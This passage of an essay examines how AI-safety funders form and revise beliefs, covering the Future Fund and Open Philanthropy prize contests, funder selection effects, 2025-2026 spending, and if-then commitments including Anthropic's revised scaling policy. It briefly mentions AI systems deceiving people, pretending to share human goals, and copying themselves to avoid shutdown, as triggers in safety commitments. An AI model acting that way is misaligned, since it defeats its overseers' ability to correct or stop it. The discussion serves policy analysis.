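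Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit the spending was a mistake. The fund therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the large prizes and the fund disagreed, the author would still get at least $200,000.

FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid, so nobody found out whether offering half a million dollars would produce an argument that changed his mind.

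The readers' comments are still useful, because Beckstead had asked them to predict how the competition might fail. One reader had started writing a case for a higher risk but got stuck, telling him, "I don't know what your cruxes are." Beckstead replied that he found Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, though the total was perhaps a bit low, and that he would probably update if someone persuaded him to change the premises. That narrowed down his cruxes, but another reader pointed out that outside reviewers had already criticised the reports he relied on, with little effect. Critics would want to know why before they spent months on another review.

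A third reader noticed that the prize rules didn't cover some of the best reasons to spend the money elsewhere. Someone could argue that the risk from AI was high but that nobody could do much about it, or that a different danger was more urgent. In the example of the two programmes, the prize covered the 40% probability but none of the payoffs. If a critic showed that X would do only 6 units of good when alignment was hard, X's expected value would fall to 3 and the foundation should switch to Y. The critic would earn nothing under the thresholds, because the decision would change but the probability wouldn't.

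### Open Philanthropy's contest

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy promised a replacement contest, partly so that people who had begun writing for the Future Fund wouldn't have wasted their time. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered much less money than the Future Fund had, with $225,000 divided among six winners. Entrants could address the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070.

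The judges were employees of the foundation, including some from its global health team. Their credences ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. An essay could succeed by changing a judge's central estimate or the spread of the judge's probabilities, or by identifying a crux that showed what to research next. Changing beliefs counted for two thirds of the marks and clarifying concepts for one third. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that nobody would tailor an essay to one judge's beliefs.

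Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports that 135 entries arrived. The winners were:

| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI in the next 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour |
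| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI that only pretends to share our goals is less than 1% likely by default |
| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | Comparisons with past events can supply starting probabilities for an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably existentially safe |
| $25,000 | Bates, also known as Froolow | Allowing for uncertainty in each step changes the picture of the risk |

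Most of these essays give reasons to worry less, so a reader asked how far Open Philanthropy's views had moved. Schukraft replied that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He explained that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own position, so it was no surprise that sceptical essays won. He also said the judges disagreed with parts of the winning essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected.

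He didn't give credences from before and after the contest or name any grant that would change. If the judges really had changed their views very little, the contest may still have been worth the money, since a view that survives a serious challenge deserves more confidence. But outsiders couldn't learn much from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, complained that readers didn't know which points the judges had found useful and which they had rejected, so hardly anyone would know what to do with the results.

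The essay about markets, for example, argued that interest rates would have been higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. Several readers thought it was already obvious that investors weren't expecting it, and one doubted that rates would rise if they were, because excited investors might lend more. Another defended the essay, arguing that people with a lot of money at stake have good reason to get such things right. A judge might have learned something about AI from the essay, learned something about investors, or merely enjoyed a clear argument, but only learning about AI would have much bearing on Open Philanthropy's grants.

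### Paying people to move a number

A prize for moving someone's estimate pays for persuasion, whether or not the entrant is right. Suppose an entrant makes two discoveries, one that would lower Beckstead's 15% to 5% and another that would bring it back up to 15%. The entrant could win $500,000 by publishing only the first, but might win no threshold prize by publishing both. A commenter on the Future Fund's announcement raised this problem and suggested paying in proportion to each change of mind, so that the entrant would profit from reporting both. The commenter also worried that two essays might reach a threshold only in combination, though the rules let the fund split a prize between them.

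Another commenter objected that moving a funder's credence a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much as moving it the whole way. A funder might have 100 decisions to make, with break-even probabilities spread evenly between 40% and 50%. If the funder's credence rises from 40% to 41%, ten decisions change, and the funder had been on the wrong side of each by half a percentage point on average. If it rises to 50%, all 100 change, and the average error was five points, so the larger rise changes ten times as many decisions and corrects errors ten times as large.

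The arithmetic supports Beckstead's preference for large changes if the new credence is better than the old one. Neither way of paying includes a check that it is. The AGI question has a date of 2043, so a judge wrongly convinced in 2022 would have paid out long before then. Open Philanthropy's credit for clear concepts helps a little, because an essay can earn it without moving an estimate up or down.

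Letting critics answer the entries before the judging would probably help more. A reader of Open Philanthropy's first announcement proposed anonymous reviews, after which authors could reply. Mowshowitz had already written a rebuttal of the essay on markets but hadn't thought to enter it in the contest. A funder could also have the judges record their credences and the grants they would make, before reading the entries and again after reading the rebuttals, to see whether an essay had changed either.

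### Whom funders listen to

Beckstead planned to read only some of the entries and expected to rely partly on researchers he trusted to tell him which ones deserved attention. He encouraged people to publish on three forums where AI risk is a common concern. Readers warned that this would favour people who already agreed with him. One recalled that half the winners of another recent competition had attracted almost no attention on the forum, and that Open Philanthropy had found them only because it had committed to reading everything. Open Philanthropy gave every entry in its own AI contest an initial blind reading.

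Alongside the six prizes, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's view of AI. The foundation hadn't funded the tournament, but by the time of the award it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later work. This is mildly encouraging, because the institute had published forecasts far below the foundation's and still received funding. But it is easier for a funder to listen to a critic it already supports than to one who thinks the subject is silly and never enters a contest.

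The sociologists Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) used published documents and interviews with people in the field to study how the foundation came to care about AI, in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. They begin in 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Karnofsky already agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk. He refused because he knew little about AI and saw few people who should have known more than he did endorsing MIRI's work. His crux was how far to trust MIRI, so a higher probability of catastrophe might not have changed his decision.

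In 2015 Open Philanthropy changed its mind about both MIRI and AI safety. Taillandier and colleagues trace this to what the foundation called a "shallow investigation", which consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had publicly raised the alarm. Karnofsky said that an open letter about AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had given him a new interpretation. He had been waiting to hear from experts, but he now thought that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the danger than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

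Taillandier and colleagues conclude that the foundation relied mainly on a kind of entrepreneurial intuition. Their history can't show that the intuition was wrong, and a funder can't help start a field by waiting until it is established. But the history does show how selection can shape a field from the beginning. A funder who asks only people who have raised the alarm will hear good reasons for alarm, and will then fund researchers who mostly accept those reasons. University researchers could face the opposite pressure. A computer science professor told the interviewers that he would have lost his funding if he had worked on AI safety.

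Publishing credences may add to the problem by showing applicants what a funder wants to hear. In a call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) tells applicants that knowing the perspective behind its grants will probably improve their chances. It adds that many strong applicants will hold very different views, but an applicant who needs a salary may pay more attention to the first statement. A funder could measure this effect by showing its credences to a random half of applicants and asking all of them for their own. Meanwhile, it could ask for independent impressions first and have someone other than the grant-maker read them.

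### What funders said in 2025 and 2026

Funders' recent statements are less about the probability of catastrophe than about when powerful AI will arrive, what money can achieve, and who is available to spend it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, explains in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) why he changed his mind. He used to doubt that work on AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought, and each year he half expected progress to slow. It didn't, and people who expected AGI soon made better predictions than he did. He adds that the same habit of expecting past growth to continue can drive a financial bubble.

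Berger gives a different reason for more than tripling the foundation's grants for technical AI safety, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The field had previously lacked useful lines of research, but better AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, and a lack of money and talent now held it back. In the two-programme example, this corresponds to an increase in what X would achieve. Someone who thought the risk was the same as before could still have supported the larger grants.

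Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that spending on AI has risen dramatically in 2026, which Berger had warned in March might not happen. The foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It expects the 2026 total to exceed $1 billion. The head of this work says she now expects transformative AI sooner because of quick progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue, and her own daily use of the systems. The foundation also expects other donors to provide a lot of new money, and wants organisations to grow in time to use it well.

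She thinks that most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off. Programme Y, which does 4 units of good either way, is an example. If she is right, learning the arrival date would be worth less to the foundation than its importance in public debate suggests. But a grant can be worth making in both cases and still be the best choice in only one. The foundation has a separate team for projects suited to AI arriving within a few years, and that team's budget should depend on how likely such an early arrival is. Neither Berger's letter nor the later statement gives a probability or specifies what evidence would make the foundation spend less.

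Staff time is now the main limit on what Coefficient Giving can do. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people can find and check the projects. A funder in this position that learned the risk was twice as high as it had thought might be unable to make any extra grants that month, but it would still matter which grants its staff looked at first.

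When EA Funds, which pools donations for effective altruist causes, launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it listed the beliefs a donor should share: that early projects need small grants which large funders seldom make, that organisations must exist before the expected influx of money, and that a few great successes will make up for many failures. These beliefs are cruxes for the decision to donate, though none is a p(doom), and EA Funds says that people who disagree with them may have a good reason not to give.

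Coefficient Giving is also paying for research that could change its choices outside AI safety. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on projects that include studying how transformative AI should change priorities in global health. Researchers might find, for example, that some health programme would lose most of its value if AI transformed medicine within ten years. A funder could act on that finding without settling whether AI will kill everyone.

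### Agreeing in advance what to do

People who can't agree on a probability can sometimes agree on what to do if a particular event happens. Karnofsky sets out this idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is an AI model whose advice could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model must not release or even store it until the developer can ensure that users can't get this advice and terrorists can't steal the model.

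Suppose Vera thinks there is a 60% chance that a company's next model will have this ability, and Walter thinks the chance is 5%. They agree that strict safeguards would cost 20 units and would prevent 100 units of harm if the model had the ability, and none if it didn't. Testing the model costs 1 unit. The table shows the expected benefit of each policy, after costs.

| Policy | Vera | Walter |
|---|---|---|
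| Strict safeguards now | +40 | −15 |
| Test, and add safeguards if the model has the ability | +47 | +3 |
| The same, but the test misses the ability half the time | +23 | +1 |

Vera and Walter would disagree about imposing safeguards now, but both gain from a reliable test and a promise to act on it. Vera expects the promise to lead to safeguards soon, and Walter expects it to cost little more than the testing. If the test misses half the dangerous models, though, Vera would rather have the safeguards now, and the two no longer agree. They also have to agree on what follows if the ability appears. The sceptics in the 2023 joint study would barely have changed their forecasts after some of the events that alarmed the other side, so they might not sign a promise based on those events.

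Much of Karnofsky's paper is therefore about testing. The ideal experiment would ask amateurs to build and release a weapon, half of them with the model's help and half without, but nobody can do that safely. Researchers could instead have people practise the hardest steps with a harmless microbe, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests consist of biology or chemistry questions for the model to answer. A model that does badly is probably far from the dangerous ability, but a good score doesn't prove that a model has it. Karnofsky suggests leaving a margin, so that the safeguards begin when a model comes close to that ability.

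A foundation could make the same kind of promise with money. For example, it could set aside $20 million for programme X and release it if outside evaluators report that AI systems can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Trustees with very different probabilities could approve this if they agreed that the report would make X the best use of the money. But programme X couldn't hire and train fifty people in the week after the report, so the foundation might have to pay for some of them in advance.

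Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how such promises can fail. This voluntary framework originally committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, in February 2026, dropped many of the earlier commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company argued that less careful competitors would take the lead if it slowed down alone. The company also said that the old rules had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

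Karnofsky, who helped develop these policies and now works at Anthropic, supported the change. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one of his original aims was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, and that this required only some embarrassment if they fell short, not an unbreakable promise. But a commenter on his post recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. So two people can sign the same if-then statement and still disagree about whether the action it specifies is binding.

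People can also get used to an event by the time it happens. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what someone in 2020 might have written as a reason to pause AI development, and suggests AI systems that behave deceptively or pretend to share people's goals. The post argues that systems have since done or nearly done these things, so companies should act as if they had promised to pause. Nobody made that promise, and it is easy to choose the conditions in hindsight. Still, someone who would have called such behaviour alarming in 2020 should be able to say what they have learned since that makes it less alarming.

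A foundation could avoid some of these problems by naming an outside judge and handing the money to a third party when it makes the promise. Then the people who would have to pay wouldn't also decide whether the event had happened.
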